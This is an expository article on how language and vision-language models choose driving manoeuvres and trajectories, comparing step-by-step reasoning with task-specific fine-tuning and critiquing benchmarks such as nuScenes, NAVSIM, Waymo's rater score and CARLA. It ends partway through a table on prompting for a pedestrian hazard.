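# Step-by-step reasoning and task-specific fine-tuning as ways to make language-model driving decisions more reliable

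## How language models drive, and how their driving is tested

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word, which lets it generate text. A vision-language model also takes images as input. Since 2023, researchers and car companies have been using both kinds to choose manoeuvres and paths for cars. Here, "driving model" means either kind when its output is a driving decision or a trajectory, which is the set of positions the car should occupy at fixed times over the next few seconds.

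Language models appeal to developers of self-driving cars mainly because they might help in rare situations. Older self-driving software uses separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, point out that hand-written rules don't cover all unusual traffic and that perception errors carry through to the later stages. Networks that go directly from camera images to a path avoid the hand-made interfaces between programs, but they remain fragile in long-tail scenarios, such as road closures and accidents, that their training data hardly cover. Language models are trained on text that describes many such events, and developers hope this knowledge carries over to driving. Where it does not, they have two main remedies. They can have the model reason in words before it acts, called chain of thought,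 or fine-tune it by training it further on driving data.

One scene can illustrate how this works. A delivery truck has stopped in the car's lane on a two-way city street, 30 metres ahead. The car is travelling at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h), its route goes straight on, and another car is approaching in the oncoming lane, some way off. A good driver might stop behind the truck or pass it on the left, depending on the gap in oncoming traffic.

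### From camera images to a trajectory

EMMA, a research model that the robotaxi company Waymo built on Google's Gemini, shows the path from input to output in a simple form. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, give the model video from cameras all round the car, a route command such as "turn left", and the ego history, which is the car's own recent positions and sometimes its speed and acceleration. The model returns a list of future positions, or waypoints, on a bird's-eye view of the road:

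$$O_{\text{trajectory}} = G(T_{\text{intent}}, T_{\text{ego}}, V)$$

$G$ is the Gemini model, $V$ is the video, and the two $T$ terms are the route command and the ego history, both written as text. A further step converts the waypoints into acceleration and steering.

The route command in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an end-to-end driving dataset released for Waymo, has only three possible values (straight, left, right). It doesn't specify speed, lane changes or small swerves around an obstacle. On the street with the truck, the command is "straight", and the ego history shows the car travelling in a straight line at 11 metres per second, which is taking it towards the back of the truck. Only the images show a reason to change speed or direction.

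The earliest language-model drivers received no images. *GPT-Driver* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) converted the output of an existing perception and prediction system into sentences for GPT-3.5, a text-only model from OpenAI. Each object had one line giving its class, position and predicted position, so the truck would have appeared as something like "truck at (0.10,30.00), moving to (0.10,30.00)", in metres to the side and metres ahead. The prompt then gave the car's speed, its positions over the last two seconds and a goal. GPT-3.5 answered in a fixed format that listed notable objects, their potential effects, a "meta action" such as moving forward with a deceleration, and six waypoints half a second apart. If the upstream detector misses the truck, the prompt won't mention it, and no reasoning over that prompt can restore it. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous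 Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) still uses GPT-Driver's task and data but replaces GPT-3.5 with the openly available Qwen3 models.

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) also worked from text, but with an unmodified model and in a motorway simulator. The program described the traffic in words, added a few similar past situations with the correct reasoning for each, and asked the model to reason step by step and then choose one action. The median run lasted fewer than 5 of 30 decision steps before a collision when the prompt included no past situations, but the median rose above 25 when the program had a memory of 40 situations. Each action was a manoeuvre such as "change lane left", so other software would have to plan the exact path around the truck.

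A vision-language model such as EMMA takes the images directly and writes the waypoints as ordinary text, digit by digit. Hwang and colleagues considered giving each location its own special symbol, which would have shortened the output, but they chose plain text so that driving tasks could use the same language as what Gemini had already learned.

Newer systems often add a separate action decoder. These systems are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs, although many authors, including Hu and colleagues, also apply the term to EMMA's design. Hu and colleagues give the general formula $a = H(F(x))$, where $F$ is the vision-language model, $x$ its inputs, and $H$ the part that produces the action $a$. In EMMA, $H$ is the model's usual text output. A separate decoder instead computes coordinates from the model's internal numerical state, for instance by direct regression, choosing among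 candidate paths, or refining random noise into a path. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) is a recent example, with its own set of network layers for trajectories inside a Qwen vision-language model, and Nvidia's Alpamayo also has a separate action decoder. With such a decoder, the model doesn't have to write out decimals, but the trajectory may depend less on the written reasoning. When waypoints follow the reasoning in one stream of text, the reasoning is at least part of the input to the waypoints, whereas a separate decoder may or may not learn to rely on it.

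### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

Authors use "chain of thought" for two different procedures, and much confusion in this literature comes from applying results about one to the other.

Step-by-step prompting does not change the model's weights. Cui, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chain-of-Thought for Autonomous Driving* how early prompts contained worked examples, and how researchers later found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone was often enough. DiLu uses prompting. The other method trains a model to write reasoning text by showing it many scenes, each paired with an explanation and an action. GPT-Driver and EMMA are both trained this way, although Hwang and colleagues introduce EMMA's method with reference to chain-of-thought prompting.

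This kind of training requires example explanations, which recordings of human driving don't include. Mao and colleagues generated theirs with a rule. They projected a hypothetical path from the car's current speed and acceleration, then listed as critical any object whose current or predicted position overlapped it. In the truck scene, this rule would produce a sentence about the truck but probably not about the oncoming car, which never crosses the straight-ahead path, even though the safety of passing depends on it. EMMA's explanations have four parts: a description of the scene, the critical objects with coordinates, what those objects are doing, and a driving decision from a list of 12 categories. Perception software identifies the objects and Gemini writes the descriptions. A simple algorithm computes the decision from the trajectory the recorded car went on to follow, so the last part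 of each training explanation summarizes the trajectory the model is being trained to predict.

GPT-Driver also includes an early comparison of prompting with fine-tuning. On the nuScenes dataset, GPT-3.5 deviated from the recorded path by an average of 3.17 metres when given examples in its prompt and 0.84 metres when fine-tuned. The collision rates were 5.30% and 0.44%, respectively. The prompted version was at a disadvantage because no more than five examples could fit into GPT-3.5's input. Both the examples and the fine-tuning data contained reasoning text, so the gap is good evidence about the effect of training but doesn't show whether reasoning helped.

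### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. For a scene $x$ and a target text of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words) $\hat w_1, \dots, \hat w_N$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\hat w_i \mid x, \hat w_1, \dots, \hat w_{i-1}).$$

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each correct next token in the target text. A correct token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total over many scenes.

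Mao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 splits a coordinate such as 23.17 into "23", "." and "17", so the model predicts the metres before the centimetres. Older planners minimise the distance between planned and recorded coordinates, $\sum_i (|x_i - \hat x_i| + |y_i - \hat y_i|)$, but the token loss does not measure this distance. If the recorded position is 23 metres ahead, two models that give "23" the same probability get the same loss for that token, even if one puts the remaining probability on "24" and the other on "73". The loss also adds up reasoning and waypoint tokens together, and a long explanation has many more tokens than six pairs of coordinates.

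A model can lower its training loss by learning any pattern that predicts the recorded answer. These patterns include shortcuts, which give the right answer in training without the understanding the task is meant to require. If the driver in a recording had already begun to brake for the truck, a model can learn to predict "continue braking" from the ego history alone, without using the pixels that show the truck.

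Updating billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources, so many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two much smaller matrices. Training changes only these smaller matrices.

### Distance from a recorded path

The commonest tests compare the plan with a recording of what a human did next. With $p_t$ for the planned position at time $t$ and $\hat p_t$ for the recorded one, average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

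$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - \hat p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert p_T - \hat p_T \rVert.$$

Papers on nuScenes usually call the same distance "L2 error". The dataset has 1,000 scenes and about 40,000 key frames, mainly from Boston and Singapore, according to *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023). The other standard measure on nuScenes is the collision rate. The evaluator places a car-sized box at each planned waypoint and checks whether it overlaps the recorded box of another road user. Both measures are open-loop, because the plan never controls a real or simulated car.

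L2 errors are comparable only when they are calculated the same way. Some researchers average the error over all waypoints up to three seconds, and others take the error at the three-second mark. The same GPT-Driver model has an average L2 error of 0.44 metres under one convention and 0.84 metres under the other.

Closeness to a recorded path is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the recorded driver passed the truck with 0.6 metres to spare and was 10, 19, 28 and 36 metres down the road after one, two, three and four seconds. A plan that runs 0.8 metres to the right of that path hits the truck, and its ADE and FDE are both 0.8 metres. A plan that brakes smoothly and stops behind the truck might reach 9.75, 17, 21.75 and 24 metres at the same times. Its ADE is 5.1 metres and its FDE is 12 metres, ignoring the sideways difference. The plan that crashes therefore scores much better on both measures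 than the plan that stops safely. The collision rate would catch this crash, but it assumes that other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

The recordings are also too easy. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark, reports that about 75% of nuScenes scenes involve only trivial straight driving. It also describes a small network, AD-MLP, that achieved state-of-the-art displacement errors although it received only the car's own motion and no images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined models that do receive images and found that speed, acceleration and turning dominated the predicted trajectory when they were included as inputs. A model can therefore achieve a low L2 error on nuScenes while making almost no use of its cameras.

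### Scores that judge the plan

NAVSIM keeps real recordings but asks what would happen if the car followed the plan. Its material comes from nuPlan, a large driving dataset, in a reduced version with 120 hours of driving. The benchmark's designers discarded scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, which left about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing. The driving model receives the sensor data once and commits itself to four seconds. A simulated car then follows the plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

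$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC falls to 0 when the car causes a collision with another road user and to 0.5 when it hits a static object. DAC falls to 0 when the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress along the route as a share of the progress a rule-based reference planner could safely make. TTC is 1 if the car's time to collision never drops below a set minimum and 0 otherwise, and C stands for comfort. If the reference planner could cover 40 metres in the truck scene and each plan got full marks for comfort, four possible plans would score as follows.

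| Plan | EP | TTC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the truck with room to spare | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Stop behind the truck | 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Pass, narrowly missing the oncoming car | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Hit the truck | any | any | 0 |

This ranking is far more sensible than the one by displacement. *NAVSIM* supports this by comparing 151 planners in a closed-loop simulator, where the plan moves the car and the planner must respond to the result. For every type of planner, the new score tracked closed-loop results better than a distance-based score did. It also separates models that use their sensors from models that do not. A network given only the car's motion and the navigation goal scored 65.6 out of 100, while the camera-based systems scored above 83 and the human drivers 94.8.

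The planner still gets no feedback during the four seconds. *S2Planner* (2026) stresses that the planner never gets a second query and that nobody in the scene reacts to it. The filter also removed scenes in which the human trajectory scored below 0.8, so it would exclude a recording in which the driver had to mount the kerb to get round a truck. Scores are increasingly clustered near the top of the scale. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for a camera-only planner, very close to the human figure.

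A second version of the benchmark is stricter. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) lists the added scoring terms, which include traffic lights, lane keeping and driving in the correct direction. Passing the truck on the wrong side of the road could now lower the planner's score, but *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that a violation does not count if the human driver committed it too. The second version also tests the planner again from synthetic scenes near the point where its first plan would have ended, which brings the test closer to a closed-loop one.

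Waymo's end-to-end set aims directly at the long tail. It has 4,021 segments of events that make up less than 0.03% of driving, including road works, debris and emergency vehicles that block the road. Xu and colleagues argue that neither ADE nor the NAVSIM score suits such events, since several responses may be acceptable and leaving the road may be the right one. Instead, expert raters look at three possible five-second trajectories per scene and grade each from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for a problem of safety, legality or late reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares the model's plan with these three paths at three and five seconds. A plan close enough to a rated path receives that path's grade $s$. Further away, the grade shrinks to

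$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max(d - 1,\; 0)},$$

where $d$ is the deviation divided by the permitted deviation, taking the worse of the sideways and lengthways ratios. At 11 metres per second or more the plan may deviate by 1.0 metre sideways and 4.0 lengthways at three seconds, and by 1.8 and 7.2 at five. Slower scenes have tighter limits. If raters gave 10 to passing the truck, a plan that trails that path by 8.64 metres at five seconds has $d = 1.2$ and earns 6.3 at that point, unless another rated path gives it more. The final score is the average over the two times, and it never falls below 4.

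Among 19 entries to Waymo's public leaderboard, ADE and RFS agreed only mildly, and some entries with very good ADE had poor RFS. This is further evidence against using displacement to measure judgement. But RFS does not check for collisions. The plan from the earlier example would hit the truck, because it runs 0.8 metres to the right of a path that clears the truck by 0.6 metres, yet it would receive full marks because it lies within the permitted deviation.

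Full closed-loop tests mostly take place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with artificial graphics. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the driving score of a route as the percentage completed, $R$, times an infraction penalty

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ counts infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light, and so on. A car that scrapes the truck and then finishes the route scores $100/1.7$, or 59. A car that stops behind the truck 40% of the way along and takes no further action has its route cut off after 180 simulated seconds and scores 40 at most. The score measures how much of a journey the car completes and how cleanly, and a timid car can come out below a careless one.

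Until March 2025, CARLA multiplied infraction penalties together, and entrants found that they could score higher by stopping partway through a route than by continuing and risking another infraction. CARLA changed the formula for that reason and advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

Most recent driving models are tested in closed loop on Bench2Drive. According to *iPad* (2025), the benchmark runs 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 metres long and built around one safety-critical situation. It reports a success rate as well as a driving score, and the two can differ widely. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists the vision-language-action model ORION with a driving score of 77.74 and a success rate of 54.62%.

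### Scores as a training signal

Any of these measures can also serve as a reward. Reinforcement fine-tuning has the model produce its own outputs, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely, so it needs no recorded answer to copy. The usual method for driving models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For one scene the model samples a group of outputs, and each output's advantage is its score relative to the group:

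$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Treated as a group, the four plans in the table have scores of 0.96, 0.83, 0.54 and 0, with a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The safe pass gets an advantage of +1.02, the stop +0.68, the near miss −0.11 and the crash −1.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the outputs with positive advantages and lowers it in the others, with limits on the size of each update.

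Because the comparison is relative, a plan's advantage depends on the other plans sampled with it. If three samples hit the truck and the fourth narrowly misses the oncoming car, the near miss gets +1.73, more than the safe pass got above. If all four crash, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scene, which is a drawback for a method meant to fix failures in rare and difficult situations. The advantage also applies to the whole output, so reasoning text that misdescribes the scene becomes more likely whenever a good trajectory follows it.

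The choice of reward also matters. Xu and colleagues note that two entries on Waymo's leaderboard, AutoVLA and Poutine, both used GRPO, but AutoVLA used ADE as its reward and Poutine used RFS. A model trained on ADE learns to match recordings, which is a flawed measure of safety.

### What counts as a failure

A low score does not show what went wrong, and step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning address different faults. In the truck scene, a driving model can fail in perception by overlooking the truck or placing it in the parking lane. Fluent reasoning can still end in a crash if it starts with an object in the wrong position. Tang and colleagues give the example of a plausible chain of reasoning that puts a pedestrian in the wrong place.

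The model can also locate everything correctly but make the wrong decision, such as pulling out in front of an oncoming car. Waiting indefinitely behind a parked truck is also a wrong decision, though a much less dangerous one. Reasoning in words has the most obvious chance to help with decisions, because the relevant considerations, such as whether the truck is parked or queueing and whether the gap is long enough, are easy to put into sentences.

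A model can also make the right decision but execute it badly. For example, its reasoning may describe passing a truck on the left with a safe margin, while its waypoints bring the car back in too early and into the truck's front corner. Tang and colleagues warn that a correct description of a scene does not guarantee a good trajectory. Driving data seems the more natural remedy for this problem, because it supplies examples of accurate paths, which general text does not.

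Finally, a correct answer can come too late. At 11 metres per second, a car that begins to brake 30 metres from the truck needs a deceleration of about 2 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. If the model first spends two seconds writing, 8 metres remain, and the car needs a deceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared, close to the limit of tyres on dry asphalt. Most of the tests above do not detect this failure. NAVSIM starts the plan at the moment of the sensor reading, however long the model took to compute it. Waymo's raters mark down late reactions in the planned path but do not consider computing time. CARLA's leaderboard normally pauses the simulation until the model has answered. Mao and colleagues could not measure GPT-Driver's response time because they could access GPT-3.5 only through OpenAI's interface.

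## What theory predicts about reasoning before acting

Delaying a driving decision by two seconds to write out reasoning is worthwhile only if the decision improves. Theory gives some reason to expect this. Writing lets a model compute in more steps, the model may learn more from explanations than from trajectories alone, and reasoning may bring out general knowledge that driving data lack. But the text adds no information about the scene beyond the model's inputs, and a model trained to imitate drivers may learn to act without using the text.

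### More steps of computation

Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each token they produce. Any computation needed before the first token must fit within those layers. If the model generates intermediate results as text, it can use them as input for further computation.

In the truck scene, deciding whether to pass takes several calculations that depend on one another. Suppose the car needs 50 metres to reach the truck, pass it and return to its lane. At 11 metres per second this takes about 4.5 seconds, during which an oncoming car at the same speed also covers 50 metres. The gap must therefore be more than 100 metres, and the model still has to compare that figure with the visible gap.

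Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that some calculations are too long for a transformer that answers immediately. They studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime number. For any fixed number of layers and any width that grows only polynomially with the input, there is a problem size at which no such transformer can answer directly. When the transformer writes out one operation at a time, five layers and a constant width are enough for arithmetic expressions of any given length, and four layers are enough for the equations. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the network's greater "effective depth", which grows with the length of the written solution because every token feeds back into the network.

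The impossibility proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision and that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, and NC¹ contains those that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyse how the number of reasoning steps a transformer writes affects which problems it can solve. A transformer gains little if the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and they know of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. If the number is proportional to the input length itself, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it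 reads its input. It does this by writing the machine's current state at each step and using attention to look up the next input symbol. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the class P. These constructions use idealised attention and a slightly modified form of normalisation. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) adds that, on the tasks it covers, the length of the reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the size of the problem.

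The theorems are about problems that grow without limit, but the truck scene needs only a handful of steps, which a model with dozens of layers might manage in one pass. The argument is stronger for a crowded junction where many road users are waiting for one another. However, the text would have to get longer as more of them arrive, and a short explanation in a fixed format may not have room for that. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that their positive results are about what a transformer can express, which doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it in training.

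### What explanations add to training

A recorded trajectory contains little information about why the human driver acted. If the driver slowed down, the waypoints don't show whether it was for a truck, a red light behind the truck or a pedestrian at the kerb. With an explanation that the driver slowed for the truck, the model can rule out the other causes and learn the right rule from fewer recordings.

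Feng and colleagues also ran training experiments on four tasks: the two mathematical tasks, plus finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list and computing the edit distance between two strings. Models trained on answers alone mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and did well on inputs longer than those in training. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that, among ordinary language models tested on open-ended mathematics, one with 3 billion parameters trained on reasoning beat one with 14 billion trained on plain answers.

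In both comparisons, the models trained on reasoning also write it out when tested, so the effect of the training is mixed with the effect of the writing. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a way to separate them. A model first reasons to reach a distribution over possible answers, and further training then teaches the same model to produce that distribution in its first answer token. Performance rose steadily with the number of training questions. If this carries over to driving, a model could benefit from reasoning during training without spending time writing it out on the road.

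The benefit depends on whether the explanations are correct. For instance, GPT-Driver's explanations leave out the oncoming car, so a model trained on them would probably learn to leave it out too.

### Knowledge that driving recordings lack

Cui and colleagues expect what they call "knowledge-driven" systems, which draw on general concepts and causal relationships, to handle rare cases better.

*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) summarises two theories of how written reasoning could improve a model's answers. The reasoning may bring relevant facts into the context, where they can influence the answer. It may also connect facts that appeared separately in the training text. Suppose a stopped truck has its hazard lights on and its tailgate down. General text contains the facts that such a truck is probably unloading, that unloading takes minutes, and that drivers may pass a stationary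 vehicle when the road is clear. A driving dataset may have no example of this situation, but a model that writes these facts down in order can choose the right manoeuvre.

The same paper cites evidence that models reason greedily, following one line of thought to a conclusion they were already biased towards. A model that begins with "the truck is queueing at the lights" may never consider the tailgate. *Post-Reasoning* (2026), drawing on the OptimalThinkingBench benchmark, notes that simple factual recall gains little from extra reasoning and sometimes gets worse. So this argument supports reasoning in scenes where the model has to combine several facts, but gives much less support for it in scenes decided by one familiar fact, such as a red light.

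### No new information about the scene

Let $X$ be everything the model receives, $R$ the reasoning text it writes, and $A^*$ the right action. Since the model produces $R$ from $X$, with at most some added randomness,

$$I(A^*; X, R) = I(A^*; X), \qquad I(A^*; R) \le I(A^*; X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equality means that adding the text to the inputs tells an ideal decision-maker nothing more about what to do. If the cameras miss the oncoming car, reasoning can't reveal it, although it can prompt caution about what might be hidden. The inequality means that a decision based on the text alone can at best match one based on the inputs. It will often be worse, since a phrase like "a car is approaching in the distance" leaves out how many metres away the car is.

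Real networks are not ideal decision-makers, so writing out reasoning can still make information easier for them to use. It can also lead them to rely on the text instead of the image. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) asked vision-language models which of two objects was in front. Zhang then kept each model's written reasoning, minus its concluding sentence, and swapped the image for one with the opposite answer. When seven open models answered directly, the swap shifted their answers by up to 76.5 points on a scale where 100 means that the answer follows the image completely. When the reasoning was present, the shift was only 2.0 to 8.9 points. Neutral filler of the same length had little effect on accuracy, so the effect came from the content of the reasoning.

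Three frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon, followed the new image even when it contradicted what they had written. The problem is therefore avoidable, but many driving models are built on the kind of smaller open models that had it.

### Imitation and the easiest route to the answer

Supervised fine-tuning rewards only prediction, so a model can learn shortcuts that fail on the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driving well, but on the road the network fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. If the dashboard is masked, the same network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian,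 and it drives better despite having less information.

The same thing happens with a car's own past motion. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game GTA V that compared two networks that were identical except that only one received the car's past positions. The network with this history predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when the networks drove, the one with history covered just over half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions, averaging 6.49 against 3.38.

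This happens because the past influences both the inputs and the driver's next action. In recordings, deceleration therefore predicts further braking without causing it. Once the network is driving, the history in its input comes from its own actions rather than those of a human who was watching the road. An intervention can reveal the mistake. If someone switched the dashboard light on by hand, a network that relied on the light would brake, but a human driver would not.

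Later work named particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat their previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the "inertia problem", in which a model keeps a stopped car stopped because it has learned that stopped cars stay stopped. The paper notes that researchers disagree about the cause, and that some blame covariate shift, in which a model's errors lead it into situations the recordings don't cover. It treats the problem as unsolved under either explanation, because no fix for one case has been shown to work on another.

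In ordinary driving, a model can take a shortcut and predict the car's path accurately without seeing the road. On nuScenes, AD-MLP, the network without cameras, had an average error of 0.97 metres when it received only the car's past trajectory, according to *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49 metres, then adding speed reduced it to 0.35, and adding the route command reduced it to 0.29. The command reveals part of the answer because it is "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than 2 metres sideways during the next three seconds. The shortcut works less well where the layout of the road matters. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* reports that a similar network's paths hit the kerb in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD, a planner that also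 used cameras.

If the ego history already predicts most of the trajectory, reasoning text can reduce the training loss only a little further, so training only weakly encourages the model to use it. But text that reveals the answer can encourage the model to rely on it. During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts the waypoints after reading a reference explanation, which was often produced with access to the recorded path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, for example, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the human driver's future trajectory and asked it to explain the causal logic. On the road, the model has to write its own reasoning without seeing the future. Theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger, though Song and colleagues found that their trained models' plans depended far more on ego history and navigation data than on the reasoning.

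### Two paths from scene to action

A driving model that reasons has two routes to its decision:

$$\begin{array}{ccc} & \text{reasoning text} & \\ \nearrow & & \searrow \\ \text{scene} & \longrightarrow & \text{action} \end{array}$$

Here "scene" means all the inputs, including the ego history. The scene can affect the action through the text, which acts as a mediator (the upper path), or directly (the lower path). If the model uses only the lower path, its reasoning may be correct and its driving good without either depending on the other.

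Training on explanations could improve driving through the lower path alone, by teaching the network to represent the scene better. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models, where training smaller models on a stronger model's reasoning raised their accuracy more than ordinary instruction-tuning did but did not strengthen the causal link between reasoning and answer.

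A simple formula shows when a stronger link would help. Let $r$ be the chance that the reasoning is right, $k$ the chance that the action follows it, and $b$ the chance of a good action otherwise. The chance of success is then

$$S = kr + (1-k)b.$$

The values below are illustrative, with $r = 0.9$ throughout.

| Scene | $b$ | No coupling ($k=0$) | Half coupling ($k=0.5$) | Full coupling ($k=1$) |
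|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.90 |

Raising $k$ changes $S$ by $r - b$ times the increase, so closer coupling helps only when the reasoning is more reliable than the direct response. If 99 scenes in 100 are easy and the reasoning is right 90% of the time in all scenes, full coupling lowers average success from about 0.99 to 0.90, even though it prevents two thirds of the failures in the hard scenes. A test set of ordinary driving would then make reasoning look harmful. $r$ is probably higher in easy scenes, but it would have to reach 0.99 there to avoid a loss.

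The formula assumes that following right reasoning always produces a good action, that following wrong reasoning always produces a bad one, and that the model is equally likely to follow either. A model that checks its text against the image could do better. If it follows right reasoning 90% of the time and wrong reasoning only 30% of the time, and the direct response is right 70% of the time in both cases, its success in the hard scene rises to 0.92, slightly above full coupling. Checking helps less when the same misperception often causes errors in both the reasoning and the direct response. If the direct response is right only 20% of the time when the reasoning is wrong, success falls to 0.89 with the same overall $b$.

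Zhang's results fit the formula fairly well for spatial questions. The change in accuracy from reasoning was close to the accuracy of the written relation minus that of the direct answer, with an average error of 1.3 points on new depth questions about natural photographs. One assumption failed: in 24% of the cases where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model wrote a true relation but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The easy scene has a parallel in *SyntaxBench* (2026), which covers character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes. Given one example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without its reasoning mode and 0.819 with it.

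### Which tasks have gained from reasoning

In 2024, the best evidence on where step-by-step prompting, or chain of thought (CoT), helped came from *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) of 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

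This pattern fits the argument from serial computation. Sprague and colleagues also found that chain of thought mainly helped models carry out calculations, and that a conventional solver did this better. In the truck scene, ordinary planning software could calculate the gap, leaving the language model to judge whether the truck is parked. That judgement is closer to the commonsense questions where chain of thought helped little.

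Older comparisons may understate how much step-by-step reasoning helps, especially for strong models. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did not stop the model from reasoning in its "direct" answers. When they cut those answers short after a few words, one commercial model's measured gain on competition mathematics rose from 2.7 to 16.0 points. However, the median gain was only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, where models combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

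Newer results on spatial questions about images are less favourable to step-by-step reasoning than the meta-analysis. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 benchmarks in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* and found that step-by-step prompts lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. OpenAI's models changed little; GPT-5 scored 69.0% with reasoning and 69.7% without. The researchers also replaced each image with a plain grey one and added the option "cannot determine". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly but only 43% when it reasoned first, and otherwise gave an answer that the grey image could not support.

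Driving also requires guessing what other people intend, such as whether an oncoming driver plans to slow down. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series on tests of inferring mental states. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most pairings on a third.

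## Experiments with step-by-step prompts on untrained models

The simplest way to test reasoning before acting is to give a general-purpose model the same driving scene twice, with no additional training, asking once for a decision alone and once for reasoning followed by a decision. Since 2025, such comparisons have mostly found small gains, no change or losses. Prompts help more reliably when they also supply information, such as traffic rules or similar past cases.

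### Two prompts for one hazard

Suppose the truck from the earlier example is parked at the kerb, leaving the car's lane clear. The car is travelling at 11 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out from behind the truck, 20 metres ahead. Another car is approaching in the oncoming lane, 50 metres away. A direct prompt might read:

> This image shows the view from your car, which is travelling at 11 m/s. Choose one manoeuvre: emergency braking, evasive steering left, evasive steering right or sudden acceleration. Answer with the manoeuvre only.

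A step-by-step prompt for the same image might read:

> This image shows the view from your car, which is travelling at 11 m/s. First list the objects that matter and where they are. Then describe how each is likely to move. Then state the main risk. Finally, choose one manoeuvre: emergency braking, evasive steering left, evasive steering right or sudden acceleration.

An error can enter at each of the four steps.

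| Step | Good answer | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pedestrian 20 m ahead, oncoming car 50 m ahead | The model overlooks the oncoming car |
| Likely movements | The pedestrian walks into the lane; the oncoming car continues | The model assumes the pedestrian will wait |
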